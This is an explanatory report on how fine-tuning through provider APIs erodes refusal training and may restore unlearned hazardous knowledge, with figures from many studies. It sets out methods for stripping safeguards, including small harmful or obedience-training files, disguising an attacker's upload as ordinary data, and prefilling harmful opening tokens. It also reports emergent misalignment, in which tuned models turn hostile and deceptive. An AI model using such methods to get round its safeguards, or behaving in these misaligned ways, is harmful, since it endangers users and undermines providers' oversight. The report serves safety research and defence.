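# Customer fine-tuning APIs and the return of capabilities a provider removed

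## How a fine-tuning service works and what removing a capability means

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a smaller set of examples so that it does a particular job better. Several companies sell this as a service. A customer uploads examples, the company trains one of its language models on them, and the customer then sends requests to the resulting model. The service is a fine-tuning API if the provider keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. The original model is the provider's model before any customer training, and the tuned model is the result of that training.

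Providers train their models to decline harmful requests, and researchers have built methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. After a customer fine-tunes a model, it may answer requests that it previously refused, or it may regain knowledge that the provider had removed. Either can happen even when every example in the customer's file looks harmless. These are separate failures, so a provider that tests for only one can miss the other.

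### One job, from upload to use

Suppose a phone company wants an assistant to answer subscribers' questions about their bills. Its staff compile a file of short conversations, each with a subscriber's question, the answer the company wants, and usually a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that sets the assistant's role. The file can be small. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the guide to a service that OpenAI is now winding down, gives a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with 50.

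Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes the later steps in more detail. After the upload, software checks that the file is in the right format and smaller than 512 MB, and Microsoft screens it for harmful material before training. The phone company picks an original model and a training method. It can also change the number of epochs (full passes through the file), the batch size (how many examples go into each update) and a multiplier on the learning rate (how big each update is). The provider fixes the rest of the procedure.

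Training takes minutes to hours. The company can track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the desired answers, and the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) it predicts correctly. The service saves a checkpoint, a working copy of the model at that moment, at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three available. The provider tests the tuned model for harmful replies and can block it. If the model passes, the company deploys it, and the billing software calls it by name like any other model. The company can also use the tuned model as the starting point for another job.

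The phone company therefore sees its own file, the loss curve and the tuned model's replies, but never the weights. The provider holds the weights of both models, runs the checks and carries all the traffic, so in principle it could inspect everything. In practice, providers limit what they keep. In AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, Amazon promises not to store training data once a job has finished, while *Is the data I upload for fine-tuning used by OpenAI?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a policy of keeping the files until the customer deletes them. A provider that no longer has the file cannot reread it if a tuned model misbehaves months later. Microsoft logs only the result of its safety test, deployable or not deployable. During use, it filters requests and replies automatically, and by default its human reviewers see only material that the monitoring system has flagged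 or that is part of a suspicious pattern.

Some services give customers more control over the tuned model. Under Meta's *Fine-tuning and evaluation (Preview)*, customers may download it and run it on their own machines, where the provider's filters and monitoring no longer apply.

### What the training changes

A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Supervised fine-tuning, the default method, raises the probability of the answers in the customer's file. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as a search for the change in weights that minimises a sum over the examples. In slightly simpler notation the loss is

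$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i; \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights and m for the number of examples. In example i, the system prompt is s, the user's message is u and the desired answer is a. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The right next token adds about 2.3 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9.

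Training lowers the loss in small steps. For each batch of examples, the software computes the gradient, which records how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta)$$

where η is the learning rate. Note what the loss leaves out. It has a term for every token of every billing answer and no term at all for how the model handles a request for malware, or for what it knows about viruses. Nothing in the objective holds those behaviours in place, so they can drift while the loss curve looks perfectly healthy.

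Changing all the weights for every customer is expensive, because each tuned model is then as large as the original. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. For an input x the layer then computes

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. For a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, the size used in GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million values, while LoRA at rank 4 adjusts about 98,000. B starts at zero, so the tuned model is identical to the original before training. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to a subset of GPT-3's matrices, which cut what the service has to store for each customer from 350 GB to 35 MB.

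Microsoft uses LoRA to train its customers' models. The method seems to sacrifice little quality. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when the data outgrew the capacity of the added matrices and, in some settings, when the batches were large. Safeguards can be lost even though the original weights are unchanged, because the model's replies depend on the sum of W₀ and BA, and BA can cancel a tendency in W₀. The provider can always restore the original model by dropping the added matrices.

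OpenAI's *Model optimization* outlines two further methods that some services offer. In preference tuning, the customer supplies a better and a worse answer to each prompt, and training shifts the model towards the better one. In reinforcement tuning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to high scores.

### Three things that go by the name of removal

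A provider can use several methods to keep a model from helping with biological weapons, and a customer's fine-tuning affects them differently.

The most common method is refusal training, in which the provider trains the model to decline harmful requests but leaves the knowledge in the weights. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) call this the primary safeguard and note that specially built prompts can bypass it.

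Unlearning goes after the knowledge itself. It changes the weights of a trained model so that the model no longer shows chosen knowledge, and it needs two bodies of text: a forget set, whose knowledge should go, and a retain set, whose knowledge should stay. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from research papers. Their retain set was general text from Wikipedia, because unlearning worked less well when the retain set resembled the forget set and taught some of the removed material back. Their training loss has two parts,

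$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

The first part pushes the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while reading) away from their usual values on forget-set text. The second part penalises any change in activations on retain-set text, and α sets the balance between the two. This method was called CUT in an early version of the paper and was later revised into RMU, which is now a standard method in unlearning research. CUT lowered the score of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on a test of hazardous biology where guessing scores 25%, and by only 1.5 points on a broad test of academic knowledge. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which a medical or IT customer might well want.

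If a provider filters material out of the data before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered text. Their stricter filter dropped every document with two or more terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering takes little compute, but a provider has to decide on it before training begins, whereas it can apply refusal training or unlearning to a model it already has. A filtered model can also still use the material when someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well.

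An output filter is a separate program that examines replies and blocks some of them before the user sees them. It removes nothing from the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) classes such filters as output suppression, which it distinguishes from removing information from the weights. Even after unlearning, a model that stops showing some knowledge may have lost it, or may only have lost the usual way of accessing it. Li and colleagues looked for leftover knowledge by training simple classifiers on the unlearned model's activations, and these did barely better than chance at picking the right answers. This is evidence that the knowledge wasn't left in a form simple classifiers could read, but it doesn't show that further training would fail to bring it back.

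### Two failures and the tests for them

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, which changes whether the model uses knowledge it already had. It can also restore knowledge that the provider removed, which changes what the model can do. The most troubling form of this is benign relearning, in which unlearned knowledge returns after training on harmless data that do not contain it. The customer then gains hazardous knowledge that was not in the upload, whereas a customer who uploads a hazardous manual already has the manual.

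Researchers usually measure refusals by the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 such requests, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. A second model, GPT-4, scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only the replies that scored 5. Other studies use different requests, judges and cut-offs, so rates may not be comparable across studies.

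The usual measure of knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark built by Li and colleagues. Each question has four choices, so guessing scores 25%. The released version has 3,668 questions, according to *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026): 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the question writers asked about knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge or leads up to it. Li and colleagues count the letter from A to D that the model rates most probable as its answer. The model cannot decline to answer, so refusal training cannot hide what it knows.

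A low WMDP score is good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge for serious misuse, but a high score shows only that it knows relevant facts. Building a weapon also takes planning and practical skill, which four-choice questions don't test. Random guessing would score about 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 25% to 40%, the model might have recovered some biology knowledge, or it might just have become better at taking tests. The researchers therefore also tested their models on 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer choices alone.

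One would expect the two measures to move separately, roughly as follows:

| State of the model | Harmful-answer rate | WMDP score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training, no unlearning | low | high |
| The same model after losing its refusals | high | high |
| Refusal training and unlearning | low | near 25% |
| The same model after its knowledge returns | low | high |

A provider could easily miss the case in the last row, because the model still refuses harmful requests and so passes a refusal test. But those refusals are now the only thing keeping users from the knowledge. A small experiment by Li and colleagues suggests how much this matters. They took two hazardous questions that a 34-billion-parameter model refused and ran an automated search for text that would make it answer. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the ordinary model, but on the unlearned version it produced gibberish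 after 2,500 steps.

### Two customers

The phone company is the first of two customers a provider has to think about. It wants an assistant that explains bills, and it has no interest in weakening the model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues describe a similar customer, who tunes a chatbot for high-school students and never checks the safeguards because they trust that these will carry over from the original model. If they don't, the customer may find out only when a student receives something harmful.

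The second customer wants to remove the safeguards. In the attack that Qi and colleagues describe, this customer chooses the training examples and little else. The provider picks the algorithm, runs it on its own machines and keeps the weights. When Qi and colleagues ran their experiments on OpenAI's service in 2023, customers could change only one setting, the number of epochs. The attacker therefore relies mainly on the training file, and an attacker who expects the provider to read it will try to make it look like the phone company's.

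The provider therefore has to use the same check for both customers. If a job fails and the provider explains which categories of harm it found, both the phone company and the attacker can revise their files and try again.

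## How fine-tuning weakens refusals

### Ten examples in 2023

Most research on how fine-tuning weakens refusals builds on experiments that Qi and colleagues ran in 2023. They tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's fine-tuning API and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own machines, and tested each model on 330 harmful requests before and after tuning.

The first experiments fine-tuned models on 10, 50 or 100 openly harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied. None of these requests appeared in the test. Ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-answer rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, and the job cost less than $0.20. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to about 80% with 50 or 100. The ten-example Llama-2 job updated the model's weights five times. OpenAI already screened training files, but this did not stop the GPT-3.5 Turbo jobs.

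The researchers then tried ten examples that encouraged obedience but contained nothing toxic. The rate reached 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened refusals, which is the result that concerns the phone company. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers that researchers routinely use to make models more useful. One epoch on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%, and one epoch on Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2's rate rose from under 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. When Qi and colleagues attached an image encoder to Llama-2 and trained it on harmless questions about pictures, the rate rose from 0% to 18.8%. They used the same system prompt before and after each job, so the prompt cannot explain the change. Higher learning rates and smaller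 batches generally weakened refusals more. More epochs did not always do so, probably because an overfitted model gets worse at answering any request, including harmful ones. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others.

Several of the same researchers restated these findings for policymakers in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). They argued that a closed model that customers can fine-tune is much closer in risk to an openly released model than regulators had assumed. The experiments support this for refusals, but a provider that keeps the weights can still filter the tuned model's traffic or shut the model off.

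### Newer models and harmless data

Both of those models are several generations old. Newer ones have the same weakness, at least among the open-weight models that researchers can train freely.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used the same 330 requests with a different judge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. Full fine-tuning raised its harmful-answer rate from 6.2% to 75.4%, while LoRA on the same amount of data lowered it to 2.4%. But after 5,000 examples, the LoRA version answered 44.8% of the requests.

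The LoRA figures are more useful for judging a fine-tuning API, both because Microsoft's service uses LoRA and because LoRA did less damage to the model's general ability. Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning cut the model's score on a broad four-choice test of academic knowledge from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples, and to 28.0% after 5,000, barely better than guessing. No phone company would deploy a model that weak. The LoRA model with 5,000 examples still scored 65.3%, so a customer would probably be satisfied with it, but it answered nearly half of the harmful requests.

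They also gave the original model extra refusal training, with either 256 or about 10,000 added examples, until it answered none of the test requests. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the version trained with 256 added examples answered 85.7% of the requests, and the version trained with about 10,000 answered 59.6%.

The widest survey so far is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to produce 138 models. Most of the jobs used LoRA and 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets. The rate of harmful answers rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 models.

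The type of data mattered a great deal. Among the seven models in the main experiment, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18, and a set of programming instructions in 15. Maths word problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose rate rose by 23 to 35 points after training on the maths problems. Repeats of the same job with different random seeds differed by up to 26 points.

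| Study | Model | Harmless training | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, OpenAI's service | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 Alpaca examples, full | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | instruction data, LoRA | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% |
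| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | instruction data, full | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | instruction data, LoRA | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | instruction data, LoRA | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% |

The smaller loss in Qwen3-32B suggests that size may help a little, but this evidence comes from one family of models, all much smaller than those that leading providers sell. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest models behave the same way.

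Results for ordinary data differ even on a single model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on the same maths problems that did it no harm in Cao and colleagues' runs. By contrast, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on a cleaned version of Alpaca and saw almost no change. Its answers to harmful requests averaged 1.13 on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit help. The training recipes, the version of Alpaca and the scoring all differ between these studies, and any of these could explain the different results. The billing conversations in the phone company's file are narrower than Alpaca and more conversational than maths problems, so the company would have to test its own model to find out whether training on them weakens its refusals.

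Models that take spoken input show the same problem, though less consistently. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) tuned three of them on random samples of harmless spoken questions, then read them harmful requests in a synthetic voice. Audio Flamingo 3 complied with 7.7% of the harmful requests before tuning and between 13.9% and 24.6% after, depending on how much data the researchers used. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate rose from 0.2% to between 5.2% and 12.3%. Kimi-Audio started at 4.6% and ended at 5.4%, 2.9% or 32.7%, with no steady trend. The paper's headline figure of 87% is a worst case on harmless data that the researchers had selected, so it does not represent ordinary tuning.

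The form of the upload can matter as much as its content. On one selected set of examples, training Audio Flamingo 3 on the recordings raised the rate to 20.2%, while training it on transcripts of the same recordings lowered it to 2.1%. Qwen2.5-Omni did worse with the transcripts than with the recordings. A provider therefore can't assume that results for text hold for speech, or that results for one speech model hold for another.

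### The first words of an answer

In 2023 Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, but they tested neither. The model might forget its refusal training, or training it to be more helpful might conflict with training it to be harmless. Later researchers have proposed more specific mechanisms.

Refusal training can achieve most of its effect by changing the first few tokens of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful test requests. When they forced the base model, which has had no refusal training, to begin its answers with such a phrase, its harmful-answer rate fell from 68.6% to as low as 2.1%. A model trained on enough text has learned how sentences that start with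 an apology tend to continue. The researchers also found that the chat model differed from the base model mainly in the first few tokens. When they supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continued it more than half of the time.

When the model was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, its probabilities also changed most at the first few tokens. Its harmful-answer rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

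That experiment used harmful data, but Guo and colleagues tested the idea with harmless data. They took their two Llama models that had extra refusal training, fully tuned them on Alpaca, and then forced each answer to begin with a refusal phrase. The rate of harmful answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other. The opening words therefore account for nearly all of the loss in the first model, but more than a third of the harmful answers remained in the second. The explanation also fits poorly with one of Cao and colleagues' examples, in which a tuned model dropped its stock refusal phrase but still declined the request, giving a warning instead of an apology.

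### Overlapping updates

Another explanation is that some harmless examples produce gradients similar to those of harmful examples, which push the weights away from refusal. If so, training on those harmless examples would do similar damage, and a provider could in principle score each example by its risk.

Guo and colleagues tested this by comparing fine-tuning on random Alpaca examples with fine-tuning on 100 examples whose gradients overlapped least with those of harmful data. The low-overlap examples did less damage to refusals, but still a lot. In the version of Llama with 256 extra refusal examples, the harmful-answer rate reached 54.2% after low-overlap data and 83.0% after random data. With a second way of measuring overlap, one of the three versions was slightly less safe after low-overlap data than after random data. Overlap therefore affects how much refusals weaken, but they can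 collapse even when overlap is low.

Wang and colleagues focus on the change in behaviour that examples train, rather than on the examples' content. An attacker's file teaches a model to answer requests it used to refuse, and a harmless file can do the same if the original model tends to refuse the harmless requests in it. Wang and colleagues trained three models on such data, and a content filter flagged none of it. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on harmful requests rose to 2.82 out of 5, compared with 1.13 after ordinary Alpaca data and 4.64 after openly harmful data.

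They also prepared four matched sets with the same answers, which differed in how often the original model refused the requests. As that share rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%, the harm score after training rose from 1.07 to 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. Each set had only one training run, but the order fits the explanation. The evidence from the weights is weaker. The update from this data scored 0.14 for similarity with an update from harmful data, compared with 0.11 for the update from matched ordinary data, on a scale where identical updates score 1. A clearer difference appeared only in the 5% of weights where the two harmless updates differed most.

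This finding should worry honest customers, who often tune a model because it refuses too much. A pharmacy whose assistant won't discuss overdoses, or a security firm whose assistant won't explain an old virus, might reasonably upload examples of the answers it wants. By Wang and colleagues' account, training on such examples can also weaken the model's refusals of other requests.

### Harm that remains readable inside the model

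A fine-tuned model might answer a harmful request because it no longer internally represents the request as harmful, or because it still does but that representation no longer leads to a refusal. The harmful-answer rate can't distinguish between these two causes. Cao and colleagues built their 138 models to tell them apart.

They used linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's activations. They fitted probes on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the tuned versions. Because they did not refit the probes, the results show that the information distinguishing the two kinds of request survived in the same form, rather than only that it survived in some form.

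They read the activations at two points. One was the last token of the request. The other was the last of the formatting markers that follow the request, where the model computes the first token of its answer. At each point they measured the separation

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

where the μ are the average probe scores of the two groups and σ is the spread of scores within them. They divided the tuned model's d′ by the original model's, so a value of 1 means that tuning changed nothing.

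At the end of the request, this ratio stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, however, models that had kept their refusals retained a median of 0.87 of the separation, while models that had lost them retained 0.38. Across all the models, those with a larger rise in harmful answers tended to retain less of the separation (rank correlation −0.87). Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and those that a model went on to answer had moved furthest.

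One request in the study asked for instructions for robbing a bank. The study scored requests just before the model's answer, on a scale where the average harmless request is 0 and the average harmful one is 1. The bank robbery request scored 1.02 in the original Llama-3.1-8B. After maths training, it scored 1.01 and the model refused. After Alpaca training, it scored 0.52 and the model began to plan the robbery.

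This is strong evidence against simple forgetting, at least for the models tested. It also counts against a claim by Roh and colleagues, who found that tuned audio models still detect harmful content but stop refusing. They said that tuning text models overwrites both detection and refusal, but it did not overwrite both in the text models Cao and colleagues tested.

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. The probes' near-perfect accuracy was also partly due to where the requests came from. On requests from other collections, the probes were weaker to begin with, and they retained a median of 0.84 at the end of the request in models that had lost refusals.

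Guo and colleagues tried to establish a cause by copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the tuned one, at the point where the answer begins. This recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. But a model computes its next word almost directly from the final layer, so copying that layer nearly always copies the word too. The result therefore does not show that the damage is located there, and Cao and colleagues could see the change by the middle layers in five of their eight models.

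The two studies agree that models still distinguish harmful from harmless requests after fine-tuning. This would also explain why Guo and colleagues could repair their tuned models with so few refusal examples, in some cases ten.

### A theory of alignment dynamics

None of this explains why training on billing questions would affect refusals. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) try to derive the effect from the training rule. They define an alignment score S as the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer, averaged over prompts. For harmful requests, an acceptable answer is a refusal.

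The argument is easiest to follow for one harmful prompt and the first token of the answer. Let π be the model's probabilities for that token. Now sort the model's possible answers by how they turn out. Let q⁺ be the distribution of first tokens among answers that end as refusals, and q⁻ the distribution among answers that end up harmful. Then

$$\pi = S\,q^{+} + (1-S)\,q^{-}$$

The model computes π from a list of raw scores, the logits z, one per token. If training shifts the logits by a small amount Δz, the alignment score changes by about

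$$\Delta S \approx S(1-S)\,(q^{+}-q^{-})\cdot\Delta z$$

So a shift matters only to the extent that it changes how likely the openings of refusals are relative to those of harmful answers. The factor S(1−S) makes the effect largest when the model is equally likely to refuse or answer.

Supervised fine-tuning moves the logits towards the customer's data. If t is the distribution of tokens in the customer's answers, then

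$$\Delta z = \eta K (t - \pi)$$

where η is again the learning rate and K describes how strongly an update on a training prompt carries over to the harmful prompt. Huang and colleagues assume that the structure of K stays roughly stable during tuning. In the simplest case, the update carries over unchanged, and refusals and harmful answers never share a first token. Putting the pieces together then gives

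$$\Delta S \approx \eta S(1-S)\Big[(q^{+}-q^{-})\cdot t \;-\; S\lVert q^{+}\rVert^2 \;+\; (1-S)\lVert q^{-}\rVert^2\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets, the driving force, is positive if the customer's answers open like refusals and negative if they open like harmful answers. Helpful billing answers almost never open with a refusal, so the term is close to zero or negative here.

The other two terms form the rebound force, which depends only on the model's present state. Training takes probability away from whatever the model now tends to write, and the squared terms measure how concentrated that probability is. Suppose the model refuses 90% of the time, and its harmful answers have ten equally likely openings. If it has ten equally likely ways to begin a refusal, the rebound force is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. If it always begins its refusals with the same word, the force is −0.9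 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89, about eleven times as strong.

To test this prediction, Huang and colleagues gave base models refusal training on four datasets, from a single fixed template to refusals in varied styles, and then trained them on Alpaca or on harmful data. Models with narrower refusal training lost their refusals faster, even when the researchers compared them at the same level of safety. The theory also predicts that earlier training leaves a trace after its visible effect has gone. In their experiments, models that had trained longer on a behaviour relearned it faster after losing it.

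The theory fits the finding about first words well, since early tokens carry the most weight in the full version of the formula. But nobody can measure the two forces in a real language model, and Huang and colleagues present their experiments as consistent with the theory, not as direct measurements. Much of the difficulty also lies in K. Whether training on an Alpaca example or a maths problem changes the response to a bank robbery request depends on how the update carries over, and the simple case above assumes an answer. The theory can explain why refusals are easily weakened, but it doesn't yet predict which customer's file will weaken them.

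### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code also began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The models expressed hostility to humans, gave malicious life advice and acted deceptively. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues counted misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared. The code alone therefore cannot have caused it, and the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter.

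Emergent misalignment is a different failure from lost refusals, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures the two separately. A model that has lost its refusals gives harmful help to people who ask for it, whereas an emergently misaligned model can give a harmful answer to an innocent question. A test made up only of harmful requests might therefore miss emergent misalignment.

It is unclear how common this misalignment is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model families and sizes, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models usually learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. Customers could do this by choosing an earlier checkpoint if their service saves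 one after each epoch. If it offers no checkpoints, they could lower the learning rate, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

The size threshold does not fit every result. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, produced strong misalignment in Gemma3-4B, a small model that reads images and text. Their training data was also harmful, about 1,500 pictures of faces with racist answers. A second model rated the tuned model's replies to unrelated prompts from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the researchers kept the worst of three replies. The average was 70.7 for questions about pictures and 41.2 for questions in text alone. With a smaller LoRA rank, the text questions scored only 1.2 while the picture questions still showed plenty of misalignment, so a provider that tested this model only in text would have passed it.

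Research on the cause points to something already in the model before tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in the original model's activations, which it links to the persona the model adopts. Removing them from the activations during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untuned model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict from activations before tuning which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared separately tuned models and found three of the five most important attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in the same places in each. These results explain how training on narrow data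 could have broad effects, but not why it draws on those directions. The competing explanations rest on such different models and data that nobody has yet tested them against each other.

### What a lost refusal reveals

The ten examples Qi and colleagues used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo were too few and too short to teach it how to write malware, commit fraud and run a political smear campaign. Stanford HAI reasonably concludes that the tuning removed the guardrails and exposed undesirable behaviour that was already there. The probe results support this, since they show that tuning hardly changes how a model represents the request.

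A rise in the harmful-answer rate is therefore poor evidence of a model's knowledge. The judges in these studies score whether an answer breaks a policy or offers harmful help, and few check whether the help would work. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, 94% of the answers to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase, but their average harm score was only 2.47 out of 5. Guo and colleagues' most heavily tuned Llama model answered 71% of harmful requests but scored close to chance on academic questions, so many of those answers were probably bad.

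These experiments also began with models that still contained the dangerous knowledge, so they can't show what happens when a provider has used unlearning first. If the knowledge is really gone, a model that stops refusing has no dangerous information to give, and its harmful-answer rate could rise to 90% without helping an attacker much. Testing whether fine-tuning brings the knowledge back requires starting with an unlearned model, fine-tuning it, and measuring how much of the knowledge returns.

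## How ordinary training brings back unlearned knowledge

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether training on harmless data brings back unlearned knowledge, mostly in models unlearned with RMU or gradient difference. A provider that used either method would normally apply it before customers could fine-tune the model, so every customer's job would start from the unlearned model. The effect of that job depends on whether unlearning deleted the knowledge or only blocked access to it. Harmless training can't restore deleted knowledge, because the customer's file doesn't contain it, but it might restore access to blocked knowledge.

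### How RMU and gradient difference work

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts on the model's activations at one fairly early layer. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{forget}} \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{retain}} \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t) \rVert^2$$

Here h_θ(t) is the list of activations at that layer when the model reads token t, and h_ref(t) is the same list before unlearning. The vector u points in a random direction that the developer draws once and keeps, and c sets how far to push the activations. The first term reaches zero only if every token of forget-set text produces the same activations, cu. The second term and α work as they did in CUT, the earlier version. CUT pushed in a direction that Li and colleagues computed by comparing prompts about being a novice and being an expert in the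 hazardous subject, a comparison RMU doesn't need.

The unlearning training changes very little of the model. In the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released, it changed three of the 32 layers, all in the first quarter of the network. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as something like a switch. Once the early layers detect a hazardous concept, they distort the activations for every later token in the prompt, and the model writes gibberish. The 24 layers above them then receive noise instead of information about the text, but their weights are unchanged.

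Gradient difference works on the model's predictions. Ordinary training lowers the loss on each token, while gradient difference raises it on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\ell_t] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\ell_t], \qquad \ell_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t};\theta)$$

where x_t is the token that actually comes next. The minus sign causes trouble. When the model gives the right token a probability of one in a million, ℓ is already 13.8, and it can go on growing. The loss has no floor, so training can keep lowering it by wrecking the model.

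Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, show how hard it is to remove hazardous knowledge without damaging other abilities. They first tried gradient difference without its retain term, which is plain gradient ascent. On Qwen3.5, this cut the score on WMDP's hazardous biology questions to 25.0%, the rate expected from guessing, but it also cut the score on a broad test of academic knowledge from 82.4% to 28.1%. With the retain term, the same model's biology score fell only from 83.2% to 81.0%. On Gemma 4, gradient difference with the retain term cut the biology score from 78.9% to 28.6%, but the model's score on school maths problems fell from 71.4% to 40.5%.

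The RMU loss depends on activations at a single layer, and the gradient difference loss depends on next-token probabilities. Neither has a term for what remains in the weights, so both can be low while the rest of the network still holds most of the knowledge it held before.

### A test for hidden knowledge

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a definition of real removal. Suppose a model learned in pretraining that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and imagine the same training run in a world where the answer was 1949. If unlearning truly removes the fact, nobody could tell from the unlearned weights which of the two worlds the model came from. Writing Y for the answer, θ for the weights after pretraining and U for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

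$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

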